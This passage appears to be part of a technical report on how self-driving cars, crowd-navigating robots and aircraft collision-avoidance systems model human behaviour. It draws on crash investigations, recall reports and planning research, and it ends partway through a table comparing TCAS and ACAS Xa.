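Each time Uber's software reclassified the pedestrian, it treated her as an object that had just appeared. A much simpler model, in which people keep doing what they were doing a moment ago, would probably have predicted that she would walk into the car's lane. Uber's model was more sophisticated, but its list of goals did not include what she was doing.

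Until 1.5 seconds before impact, none of the predicted paths entered the car's lane, so the car continued at about 44 mph. It then planned to steer around her, but 0.3 seconds later that was no longer possible, and avoiding her would have required braking harder than Uber's limit of 0.71 g, or 7 meters per second squared. In such an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second, because Uber was worried about false alarms. After that second, braking within the limit could no longer prevent a crash, and Uber had not designed the software to brake hard just to soften an impact. The software sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph.

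Uber relied on the operator in the driver's seat to handle emergencies. She was streaming a video on her phone and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding in time. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight of operators as contributing factors.

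The NTSB did not name the prediction failure as the probable cause, but it did find that Uber had failed to manage a risk the company should have anticipated. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Their operators reported occasionally meeting people who crossed outside crosswalks, and Uber trained operators for this, but its prediction software had no goal to represent such crossings.

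After the crash, Uber changed its software to include crossing outside a crosswalk among a pedestrian's possible goals and to keep an object's past positions when its classification changed. It also removed the one-second delay and let the car brake hard to soften an unavoidable crash. Uber had previously switched off the Volvo's original emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, but now left it on.

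Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a newer version of its software. It reported that this version would have recognized the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before. That would have been enough time to stop, since a car traveling at 44 mph and braking at 0.71 g stops in about 2.8 seconds. Besides better path prediction, the new version included other changes, so the simulation doesn't show how much of the improvement came from prediction alone.

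### Vehicles that moved in unusual ways

On March 23, 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran into the back of an articulated city bus in San Francisco. The bus had a front and a rear section joined in the middle. According to Cruise's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the car detected both sections as the bus pulled out from a stop, but the rear section then hid the front one. When the bus slowed down, the software treated the hidden front as still moving forward and predicted that the rear would follow it, so the car braked too late.

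The rear section was directly ahead and slowing down, but the software relied too heavily on its prediction for the part that was out of view. Cruise had introduced the fault in a January software release. It updated its cars two days after the crash and recalled 300 units of the software.

On December 11, 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was driving straight along a shared center turn lane, pulling a pickup truck backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the lane beside it. A Waymo car approaching from behind in the adjacent lane hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured no one.

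According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo's software may have mispredicted the motion of a towed vehicle that stays at an angle and doesn't follow directly behind the vehicle towing it. The report doesn't give the predicted path, but a model that predicts vehicles will move roughly in the direction they point would get this motion wrong.

Two human drivers might also have hit the pickup, but each would have had to make a separate mistake. Cars that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake in the same situation. But one update can also correct the whole fleet. Waymo updated all 444 affected vehicles between December 20 and January 12.

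A better model of how people make decisions would not have prevented either crash. The bus driver chose to brake, but the car only had to respond to the bus slowing in front of it. The tow truck driver was in the wrong lane for going straight, but the recall report attributes the danger to the unusual angle of the pickup.

### Too sure that a car would pull out

On April 8, 2025, an unoccupied robotaxi operated by Zoox, a subsidiary of Amazon, collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas. No one was injured. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes a defect that affected the robotaxi at speeds above 40 mph. When another vehicle edged out of a driveway toward its lane, the robotaxi could make "an inaccurately confident prediction" that the vehicle would keep going, and plan its path accordingly. If the vehicle stopped instead, the robotaxi could not respond in time.

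Assuming that the other car will pull out can be cautious or dangerous, depending on how the robotaxi responds. For example, steering to pass behind a moving car is safe only if the car keeps moving, whereas braking would be safe whether or not it stops.

A driver who edges forward might be about to pull out or might be trying to see past a parked van. A model can reasonably assign a higher probability to pulling out, but it should leave a substantial probability for stopping. Under the assumptions of the yielding example, a planner would rely on the other car pulling out only if the predicted chance of its stopping was below 1 in 10,000. Watching a driver in a driveway would rarely justify that much confidence. Even with correct probabilities, a planner that considers only the most likely future would ignore the chance that the driver stops.

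Higher speed makes it harder to recover from a misprediction. A car that brakes at 7 meters per second squared needs about 23 meters to stop from 40 mph, four times as far as from 20 mph. Zoox's simulations indicated that the problem occurred only above 40 mph, so two days after the crash it resumed driverless service in areas with lower maximum speeds. It had updated all its vehicles by April 17, and the recall covered 270 of them.

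### How a new predictor led cars past school buses

Texas, like other states, requires drivers to stop for a school bus flashing its red lights and to stay stopped while children get on or off. In the fall of 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove past them.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The software already had a rule against blocking "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. If the software classified the car as blocking one, the car could move to clear the path. This rule had not led cars past stopped school buses in the way the report describes until Waymo released new software on August 20, 2025, and deployed it widely in mid-September.

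The new release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes judged that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. It then drove on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm extended.

The new predictor may have been at least as accurate overall as the old one. For example, a rule might tell the car to move when the predicted chance that it is blocking a bus is above 50%. If the old predictor gave 30% for a bus that was loading children and the new one gives 60%, the car now drives on where it used to wait. These numbers are invented, and Waymo's actual rule may work differently, but they illustrate how an update can pass a test of average prediction accuracy and still make a car more dangerous. Engineers also have to test how the new predictions change the result of every rule that uses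 them.

Waymo said the main fix in its update was to make staying stopped for a school bus take priority over getting out of another vehicle's way. This should be more reliable than just improving the predictor, because the car should stay stopped even when it wrongly predicts that it is in the way.

In the first known case, on September 22, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October while investigating a rise in such incidents. The company installed the fix between November 5 and 17 and filed a recall for 3,067 vehicles in December. By then it had linked 12 traffic citations to the problem and knew of no collisions.

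The full fix came eight weeks after the first known case, compared with two days for Cruise and nine days for Zoox. The Cruise and Zoox errors each caused a collision that could not be overlooked. A car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone can complete its trip normally, so the company has to notice a pattern of such cases.

### What investigators have found since the fix

NHTSA had begun investigating before Waymo finished the update. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, which opened the investigation in October 2025, cites a media report of an incident in Atlanta. The school district in Austin, Texas, then recorded 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses since the start of the school year. In one, the car passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

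Five of the 19 cases came after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem (Wessling, *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures*, 2025). The district asked Waymo to stop operating while buses were picking up and dropping off children. Waymo believed its fixes were sufficient and refused (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). By January 2026, the district had counted about two dozen cases (Claims Journal, *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps*, 2026).

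The NTSB has published preliminary findings on one case that happened after the fix and had a different immediate cause. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on the morning of January 12. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. No one was hit.

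In this case, the car stopped correctly and drove on after a person gave it the wrong answer. The published findings do not mention any prediction of what the bus would do. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause and has since added another Austin incident, from March 25, to its investigation, as Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports.

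In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a recall solved the problem. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) puts that at nearly three-quarters of Waymo's own fleet. NHTSA said most of the incidents happened after Waymo reported the fix was complete, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March.

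The rate of incidents could have fallen a lot after the fix even though most of the incidents came after it. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months, while the period after the fix may be several times longer. Comparing the rates would require the dates of the incidents and the number of stopped school buses the cars met. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA's filing keeps even the total number of incidents confidential.

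The later incidents show that the December recall did not end the problem, as safety researcher Koopman had already argued in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. The January case suggests that the changed predictor was one of several causes. The original fix may also have been incomplete. NHTSA has opened a query to determine why the later incidents happened, but it has not yet reached a conclusion.

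### Other incidents in 2026

Not every recent Waymo incident is a prediction failure. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child reported minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). It is examining whether the car was cautious enough for its surroundings, according to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*.

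Neither agency has attributed this collision to a wrong prediction. It is still relevant because a model that predicts only the people a car can detect assigns no probability to a child being behind a parked vehicle, while a careful driver near a school slows down in case a child is there.

Two other Waymo recalls in 2026 involved the road itself. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers cars that could slow but fail to stop for flooded lanes on faster roads. Another NHTSA recall notice covers cars that could enter closed freeway construction zones and continue at speed.

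### How do these cars compare with human drivers?

Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025 and were adding about 2 million a week. Wessling reports that, by Waymo's own figures at the end of that year, they had 91% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers, and 92% fewer crashes involving pedestrians.

The comparison counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, which avoids arguments about blame. But it comes from the company, and it doesn't cover Zoox or other competitors. It is also less informative about deaths, which are too rare for a reliable comparison. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each road death, so human drivers would be expected to cause only one or two deaths in 100 million miles.

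Crash rates also leave out dangerous behavior that doesn't injure anyone. Every school-bus case in the December recall would count as a trip without a crash. At about 2 million miles a week, the 12 citations in that recall work out at roughly one per 1.2 million miles. Most of those miles were nowhere near a school bus, so the share of stopped school buses that the cars passed illegally would be a more useful figure.

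Waymo's chief safety officer has said that its cars are safer than human drivers around school buses. Human drivers often break this law, as the January 12 case illustrates. Waymo considered how often they do so before deciding on the recall. Outsiders can't check the safety claim without knowing how many stopped buses Waymo's cars encountered.

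## Should a planner count on people reacting to it?

People usually make room for a machine that comes toward them. If a planner doesn't account for this, it may find no way through a crowd that a person could easily cross. But counting on it can cause a collision when someone doesn't make room, as happened when Google's test car pulled out because its software predicted that a bus would slow down.

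### The freezing robot problem

A robot that treats people as moving obstacles predicts where each person will go, then looks for a path that avoids all the predicted positions. In a dense crowd, there may be no such path. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) calls this the "freezing robot" problem. The planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes needless detours, even though a usable path typically exists.

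The further ahead a planner looks, the larger the area where each person might be, and in a crowd these areas soon cover the whole floor, leaving the planner no clear path. But Trautman and Krause argue that better predictions of each individual would not solve the problem. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, gives the example of a group walking shoulder to shoulder. Even a planner that knew each person's path exactly would find no gap and would send the robot around the whole group, even if the people in it were willing to let it through.

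Trautman and Krause's model therefore predicts everyone's paths together and includes the robot as one of the walkers:

P(all paths) ∝ P(robot's path) × P(person 1's path) × P(person 2's path) × … × ψ(all paths)

Each P on the right is a prediction for one walker alone. The factor ψ (psi) is close to 1 when everyone keeps apart and drops when any two walkers come too close at the same moment. The planner finds the most probable combination of paths, in which the people and the robot all shift a little to make room for each other. It then moves the robot one step along its path and recalculates.

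The researchers first tested the model on video of pedestrians at a university building in Zurich. They gave the planner the start and destination of a pedestrian who had walked through a crowd. Over the ten runs that Trautman reports, its paths were on average 2% shorter than the pedestrians'. A planner that ignored cooperation took paths 6% longer than the pedestrians', usually because it went around the crowd. But the people in the video had already made room for the pedestrian whom the robot replaced. The test therefore shows that the model can anticipate the gaps people open for one another, but it doesn't show whether they would make room for a robot.

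In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested whether a planner should count on people reacting to it by sending a robot 6 meters through the lunchtime crowd in a Caltech cafeteria. They completed 488 runs. An operator stopped the robot if it came within a meter of someone and neither of them was making progress toward avoiding a collision, and the researchers counted these runs as unsafe.

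| What the planner modeled | Runs | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
| People's likely destinations | 126 | 63% |
| Cooperation | 89 | 28% |
| Both | 108 | 19% |
| Nothing (a person steered by remote control) | 85 | 0% |

The planner without cooperation was less safe partly because it was so cautious. It often found no safe path through the crowd and crept along the walls, where the robot couldn't steer precisely enough.

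The gap between 63% and 19% exaggerates the benefit of modeling cooperation, because the planner without it faced dense crowds more often. If the best planner had met the same mix of crowds, the paper's counts imply that about 32% of its runs would have been unsafe. This estimate is rough because that planner had only five runs in the two densest groups, all unsafe. Modeling cooperation still seems to have roughly halved the share of unsafe runs.

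The researchers also tried a simpler planner that drove straight toward the goal and slowed down whenever it predicted a collision. It was always safe, but above 0.55 people per square meter it stopped and waited for the crowd to thin.

A robot can avoid some freezing without relying on anyone to step aside. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) predicts where pedestrians are heading, identifies the zone where the robot would get stuck or be in the way, and steers the robot around it. Combined with a learned collision-avoidance method, it reduced freezing by more than 80% in challenging scenarios. But this requires free space, which a packed corridor may not have.

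### Planning for the other driver's response

Cars that treat other drivers as obstacles can get stuck in much the same way, whereas human drivers nudge into the next lane and expect someone to slow down. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, built a planner that takes such responses into account. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, describes how it works:

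1. Before the drive, the researchers use recorded driving to estimate a reward function for human drivers.
2. The planner considers a possible plan for the car and assumes that the other driver will know it.
3. It calculates the driver's best response, meaning the actions that earn the driver the most reward given that plan.
4. It scores the plan by the reward the car would get if the driver responded that way.
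5. It works out how a small change to the plan would change the driver's response, and uses this to improve the plan.
6. The car carries out the start of the best plan it has found, and the planner repeats the process from the new situation.

In the notation of the yielding example, where s is the situation, a the car's action and h the driver's, the planner chooses

the a that maximizes R_car(s, a, h*(a)), where h*(a) is the h that maximizes R_driver(s, a, h)

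This is a leader-follower model, also called a Stackelberg game. The car leads by choosing a plan, and the driver follows by choosing the best response to it. The driver never tries to influence the car.

The planner produced several maneuvers that nobody had programmed. The car merged in front of a person to make them slow down, and blocked two lanes to make them move to a third. At an intersection it backed up slightly, which got the other driver to go first. Sadigh and colleagues then had people drive alongside the car in a simulator. The results suggest the planner can get real people to respond as intended, at least when they are paying attention to driving in a study.

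An automated car can also give weight to what the other driver wants. *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (2018) describes a test in which 21 people had to swap lanes with an automated car on a simulated two-lane highway. The researchers tried six settings for how much the car favored its own reward over the driver's. Both vehicles merged sooner with a setting that balanced the two rewards.

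### People who do not respond

A best-response model assumes that the other person has noticed the robot. In the cafeteria, people often hadn't, so cooperation depended on the robot's appearance as well as its planner. The first version had a camera about a meter off the ground with a laptop on top, and it was nearly invisible in crowds denser than 0.3 people per square meter. Trautman and colleagues rebuilt it to roughly the size and shape of a human torso, and added a sun hat and a tablet for a face.

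Adding ordinary noise to the model doesn't fix this. Suppose the other driver in the yielding example would lose 10,000 units in a collision, just as the self-driving car would. With a beta of 1, the Boltzmann model puts the probability that the driver hits the car at roughly exp(−10,000), which is effectively zero. If one driver in 1,000 fails to look, the true probability is ten times the level at which going first stops being worthwhile. The formula assigns lower probabilities to mistakes that cause larger losses, but a driver who hasn't seen the car can't take the loss into account.

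Some people notice a robot and still don't make way. One man in the cafeteria realized that the robot was turning in place to look for a clear path, and he kept moving to stay in front of it.

*Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans* describes a planner that allows for both kinds of behavior. It models a person as trying to reach a goal with little effort, and a "danger awareness coefficient" of 1 or 0 determines whether the person also tries to keep away from the robot. The robot first gives each value a 50% probability, then updates the probabilities as it observes the person's movements.

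The update can be very fast. In the model, a person has 25 possible movements at each step and is assumed to make the best one half the time and otherwise pick one at random. The best movement therefore has a probability of 52%, and every other movement 2%. If a concerned person and an unconcerned person would move differently, a single step that fits the unconcerned one raises the probability that the person is unconcerned from 50% to 96%. The robot learns nothing while both would move the same way, and they may not move differently until the person is already close.

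The researchers tested this on a real wheeled robot that moved at most 0.1 meters per second in each direction. It distinguished between a concerned and an unconcerned person walking toward it, and its path deviated 62% more from the shortest route when the person was unconcerned. The test is encouraging but small, and such a slow robot has far more time to correct a wrong guess than a car does.

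### When each side expects the other to yield

A driver may see the self-driving car and still expect it to wait. The table extends the yielding example to both sides, listing the self-driving car's result before the other driver's.

| | Other driver waits | Other driver goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-driving car waits** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Self-driving car goes** | 1, 0 | −10,000, −10,000 |

Two outcomes are stable: the self-driving car goes and the other driver waits, or the driver goes and the car waits. In either case, neither can do better by changing their choice alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. The payoffs are symmetrical, so the table doesn't determine which outcome will occur.

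The leader-follower planner avoids this problem by assuming that the car chooses first. If the car goes, the driver's best response is to wait, and the car gets 1. If the car waits, the driver's best response is to go, and the car gets 0. So the car goes. But a driver who reasons the same way also goes, and they collide. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) objects that this kind of planner treats the human as a pure follower, when the human and the car influence each other.

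In practice, both sides can revise their choices. The planner recalculates many times a second, so it can still yield if it detects that the driver isn't slowing, as long as there is room to stop. Traffic rules also settle many of these conflicts by providing the kind of shared convention that separately trained Hanabi agents lacked. The rules help less when two lanes merge without a clear priority or when a driver waves someone through.

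Sadigh gives two reasons for not modeling the full game, in which the driver also tries to influence the car. Solving it takes too much computation, and people tend not to follow Nash equilibria in everyday tasks. Recent planners have made the computation more manageable. Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Driving is a Game*, start with a neural network that predicts several possible paths for each nearby vehicle, and a separate program that proposes paths for the self-driving car. Their method then goes through the vehicles in turn. It raises the weight of paths that make good progress and lowers the weight of those that conflict with the paths the others will probably take:

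new weight = old weight × exp(c × reward of the path)

After a fixed number of rounds, the weights approximate a Nash equilibrium. The number c is the planner's confidence that this reasoning describes a particular driver. It rises when the driver's movements fit the adjusted prediction better than the network's original one, and falls otherwise. When c is low, the weights hardly change, and the car plans more cautiously around the original prediction.

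This still doesn't ensure that the driver has the same equilibrium in mind. In the yielding example, this kind of procedure tends to settle on whichever outcome the starting predictions favor. If the network predicts that the driver will almost certainly wait, "car goes, driver waits" gains weight with each round, whatever the driver intends. The confidence value can correct this only after the driver does something that doesn't fit.

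Distelzweig and colleagues report an 11% improvement over the best earlier planners in lane-change scenarios that require a lot of interaction. Their benchmarks are simulations, including one built from recorded driving. A simulated driver reacts according to its program, so the improvement is weak evidence about how often real drivers would choose the other equilibrium.

### Waiting to see what the other driver does

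A planner can make a contingent plan, which specifies different actions depending on what the other driver does. The planner then doesn't have to decide in advance whether that driver will yield. For a left turn across oncoming traffic, the car might edge into the intersection, turn if the oncoming car slows down, and wait if it doesn't.

Rhinehart, He and colleagues (2021), in *Contingencies from Observations*, compared this approach with two simpler ones in a driving simulator. All three planners had to make the turn in front of a car that might or might not yield:

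- The cautious planner chose one fixed path that had to work whatever the other car did. The best such path was to wait outside the intersection until the other car had passed.
- The overconfident planner chose the paths of both cars, as if it controlled the other one too, so it always assumed that the other car would yield.
- The contingent planner used a network that predicts each car's next position from where all the cars have been so far. It optimized how its own car would respond, averaged over the different things the other car might do.

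The researchers also tested the planners on overtaking and on right turns into an occupied lane, with 30 runs of each maneuver. The table shows how many runs were as quick as an expert's and had no near-collision.

| Planner | Left turn | Overtaking | Right turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfident | 9 | 12 | 9 |
| Contingent | 28 | 27 | 27 |

The overconfident planner had a near-collision every time the other car didn't yield. The cautious planner scored zero because it was slow, but it eventually completed all 90 maneuvers, while the contingent planner completed 83. The cautious planner might be the better choice for a passenger in no hurry.

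The other cars followed scripts the researchers had written, and the network learned from recordings of similar scripts. The experiment therefore shows how much a contingent plan helps when the behavior model is about right. Real drivers also hesitate or slow down without meaning to yield, which makes them harder to predict.

The yielding example shows how much depends on reading people's reactions correctly. Suppose half of all drivers yield, and edging forward lowers the car's score by 0.1. Going without looking is worth about −5,000 on average, and waiting is worth 0. Edging forward and then going only if the driver yields is worth 0.5 − 0.1, or 0.4. But if the car misreads more than about one in 12,500 non-yielding drivers as yielding, this contingent plan becomes worse than waiting. The car still has to be very reliable, but judging what a driver is doing now is easier than forecasting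 what the driver will do. Staying out of the driver's path until the driver has nearly stopped can make the judgment easier still.

The car can also act to learn about the other driver. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) extended the leader-follower planner by rewarding the car for reducing its uncertainty about the other driver's style or attentiveness. At an intersection, for example, the car inches forward to see whether it can go through. Actions like this identified drivers' characteristics significantly better than passive observation did. Such a test has to be safe even if the driver isn't looking, since inattention is one of the things it is meant to detect.

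I think the best answer to the dilemma in ordinary traffic is to let a planner invite a reaction, as long as it keeps a safe way out until it has observed one. Planning for the worst that anyone could do would be more cautious, but it would make a robot freeze even sooner.

### Pedestrians who know the car will stop

People also learn what to expect from the machine. If self-driving cars always yield, pedestrians may stop yielding to them. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) analyzes this with a version of the game of chicken in which a pedestrian wants to cross in front of an approaching car. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Driving change*, the pedestrian in the model gave way to a human driver, who might be drunk or distracted. When the car was self-driving, the pedestrian crossed and the car had to stop.

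The pedestrian faces the same calculation as the car in the yielding example. If crossing now gains 1 unit and being hit loses 100,000, stepping out is worthwhile only when the chance that the car fails to stop is below 1 in 100,000. Few people would trust an unknown driver that much, but people might trust a car they have seen stop every time. The pedestrian then acts first and the car responds, which reverses the order assumed in Sadigh and colleagues' planner.

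Millard-Ball expects this to help cities become more pedestrian-friendly, but also to slow self-driving cars in urban traffic. UC Santa Cruz reports that the slowdown could hold back their adoption. A car that stops for everyone on a busy street has much the same problem as the robot that froze in the cafeteria. Its designers could make it more assertive, but pedestrians wouldn't believe that it might fail to stop unless it sometimes did.

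The prediction comes from a model, not from observing pedestrians, and it requires people to know which cars are self-driving. The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* reports Millard-Ball's point that people may find it difficult to tell while human-driven and self-driving cars share the road. People who can't tell may keep waiting until they are sure a car has seen them. They are less likely to wait for cars that are easy to recognize, such as Waymo's, which have conspicuous roof sensors.

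The man who kept stepping in front of the cafeteria robot was taking advantage of a cautious machine, though he seems to have done it for fun. Pedestrians who want to cross a road have a more lasting reason to do the same. If they start stepping out in front of cautious vehicles more often, planners trained on older recordings will be too likely to keep going.

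## What if safety depends on a person following an instruction or stepping in?

The safety of some systems depends on a person following an instruction or stepping in when something goes wrong. Aircraft collision avoidance is the best-documented case, because its designers wrote down their model of the pilot and radar has recorded what pilots actually do.

### The pilot that TCAS assumes

All large passenger and cargo aircraft must carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). It tracks nearby aircraft by radio and alerts the crew to possible threats. If a collision could be less than a minute away, it issues a resolution advisory, a spoken instruction such as "Climb, climb". The pilot then has to fly the maneuver.

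*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes how TCAS chooses an advisory. It extends both flight paths in straight lines to see whether the aircraft will soon pass too close. If so, it calculates what would happen if its own pilot waited 5 seconds and then accelerated upward or downward at 0.25 g. It picks the direction that gives more separation, then the gentlest climb or descent that gives enough.

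Under a typical advisory, the pilot must climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. From level flight, the assumed pilot reaches that speed about 8 seconds after the instruction. Each second the pilot starts late reduces the separation by 25 feet. Safety analysts count a near mid-air collision when two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally, so starting four seconds late can use up the whole vertical margin.

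### What pilots do

*Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories* (Londner and Moss, 2018) analyzed 80,955 encounters recorded by radar, mostly around large US airports, in which the first advisory was to climb or descend. A pilot counted as responding if the aircraft reached 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds. Pilots responded in 56% of encounters, or 62% excluding approaches to parallel runways.

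The response rate depended heavily on the situation. Away from parallel approaches, pilots responded to 69% of descend advisories and 58% of climb advisories. When an advisory told them to reverse a climb or descent, the rate was 47%. On parallel approaches it was 7%. Nearly all the advisories on parallel approaches told crews to climb when they were about to land, which would mean abandoning the landing, often because of an aircraft they could see. Some of the high rates are also misleading, because a pilot already descending at 500 feet per minute is counted as responding to a "descend" advisory without changing anything.

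*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examined a year of European radar data. Eight seconds after an advisory to climb or descend, 27% of pilots had not responded or were going the wrong way, 39% had responded too weakly, and 31% were following the instruction properly. With advisories to level off included, the share who had not responded or were going the wrong way fell to 10%.

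These figures allow for the pilot's reaction time and the limit on acceleration. Drozdowski and Michalski report in *What's going on up there?* that only 38% of advisories counted as followed under a stricter method without that allowance. Part of the shortfall comes from the method itself, because even a pilot who responds exactly as TCAS assumes doesn't quite reach the required speed from level flight within 8 seconds.

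Ignoring an advisory is not always a mistake. Londner and Moss cite an analysis in which 51% of US advisories came when the aircraft were already safely separated by 500 feet of altitude. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* (Stroeve, 2023) cites a survey of 3,800 pilots, whose most common reason for not following an advisory was that they had seen the other aircraft. *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (Lee and Wolpert, 2011) uses level-k reasoning to model pilots who weigh the advisory against their instruments and what they can see.

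Stroeve also cites recordings of 79 advisories from aircraft of four European airlines. On average, pilots took close to 5 seconds to respond, although most accelerated less than the model assumes. TCAS's timing is therefore about right for pilots who respond, but the assumption that all pilots will respond is a bigger error.

Even with the correct average response rate, a model can still underestimate collision risk. Londner and Moss simulated nearly 4 million encounters with two pilot models that both averaged a 66% response rate. One used 66% in every encounter, while the other varied the rate with the situation. When both aircraft had TCAS, the estimated collision risk was 21% higher with the second model, because pilots were least likely to respond in the encounters where responding would help most. The true difference may be smaller, because some of the low rates came from real encounters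 in which the crews could probably see the other aircraft and safely ignore TCAS, whereas the simulated aircraft were on course to collide.

### The Überlingen collision

On July 1, 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing all 71 people on board. One crew had received an instruction to climb from TCAS, the onboard collision avoidance system, and the other had received one to descend. The first crew instead followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. The second crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended.

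Kochenderfer and colleagues say that TCAS could have prevented the collision by recognizing that one crew was not complying and telling the other to climb instead. Engineers later changed TCAS to handle this situation. International procedures require pilots to follow an advisory even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. But a rule written for one kind of failure doesn't help with others, which is partly why engineers designed a successor to TCAS.

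### Planning for a pilot who may not comply

The successor, ACAS X, replaces most of TCAS's hand-written rules with a table that a computer works out in advance. The calculation starts at the moment when the aircraft could collide, gives a collision a high cost, and works backward one second at a time. For each situation and each possible advisory, it computes

expected cost = cost of the advisory + Σ P(next situation) × lowest expected cost from there

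The sum covers the situations that could follow. The pilot model affects their probabilities, since a "climb" advisory is less likely to produce a climb if the pilot may not respond. In flight, the system looks up the advisory with the lowest penalty every second.

As described earlier, the pilot in an early version has a 1/6 chance each second of starting to comply with a first advisory. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer (2011), in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, tested two versions of this pilot that respond differently when the advisory changes. Both have a 1/4 chance each second of starting to follow the new advisory. Until then, one stops maneuvering, while the other may keep following the old advisory. The table built for the second pilot reverses its advisories in more situations, to leave time for the pilot to switch.

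During the flight, the system updates its estimate of whether the pilot is complying:

new P(complying) ∝ P(observed vertical speed if complying) × predicted P(complying)

Suppose the pilot model gives a 1/6 chance that the pilot has started to climb, and the observed speed is ten times as likely if the pilot has started as if they haven't. The probability that the pilot is complying then rises from 17% to 67%. A second similar observation raises it to 96%, after allowing for the chance that the pilot started between the two. The system weights the costs in its table by these probabilities when it chooses the next advisory.

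Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer ran half a million simulated encounters between an aircraft with the system and one without. They compared tables built for three kinds of pilot, including one who always responds after a fixed delay, and tested each table with all three kinds. The results below are near mid-air collisions per million encounters.

| System | Fixed delay | Random delay, stops when the advisory changes | Random delay, may continue the old maneuver |
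|---|---|---|---|
| Built for a fixed delay | 58 | 140 | 93 |
| Built for a pilot who stops | 59 | 72 | 65 |
| Built for a pilot who may continue | 73 | 79 | 67 |
| TCAS | 113 | 269 | 206 |

The table built for a fixed delay was the safest when pilots responded after that delay, but its collision risk rose by 142% with the random pilots who stopped. The table built for those random pilots was almost as safe when pilots were punctual. All three tables were also safer than TCAS with every kind of pilot, and they issued advisories in about 12% or 13% of encounters, compared with 48% for TCAS.

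These simulations had perfect sensors and no pilots who had decided to ignore the system. If pilots have a 1/6 chance of starting to respond each second, 99% do so within about 25 seconds, provided the first advisory stays in force. In reality, many never respond. The system can detect that a pilot has not complied so far, but its model still predicts a 1/6 chance of starting in the next second, which is a poor prediction for a crew who can see the other aircraft and have chosen to carry on.

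EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) tests TCAS and ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for large aircraft, in simulated European encounters. Compared with TCAS, ACAS Xa improved safety by 16% to 24% when pilots followed their advisories and by about 47% when one pilot did not. It also issued about 60% fewer advisories, which may improve compliance, since frequent false alarms can lead pilots to ignore real ones. TCAS did slightly better between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft had a collision-avoidance system.

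### How much does the choice of system matter?

Stroeve compared TCAS with a development version of ACAS Xa in artificial encounters that would have ended in a near mid-air collision without either system. The table shows how many of every 10,000 encounters still ended in a near mid-air collision.

| Flight paths | TCAS, both pilots respond | ACAS Xa, both respond | TCAS, one ignores it | ACAS Xa, one ignores it |
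|---|---|---|---|---|
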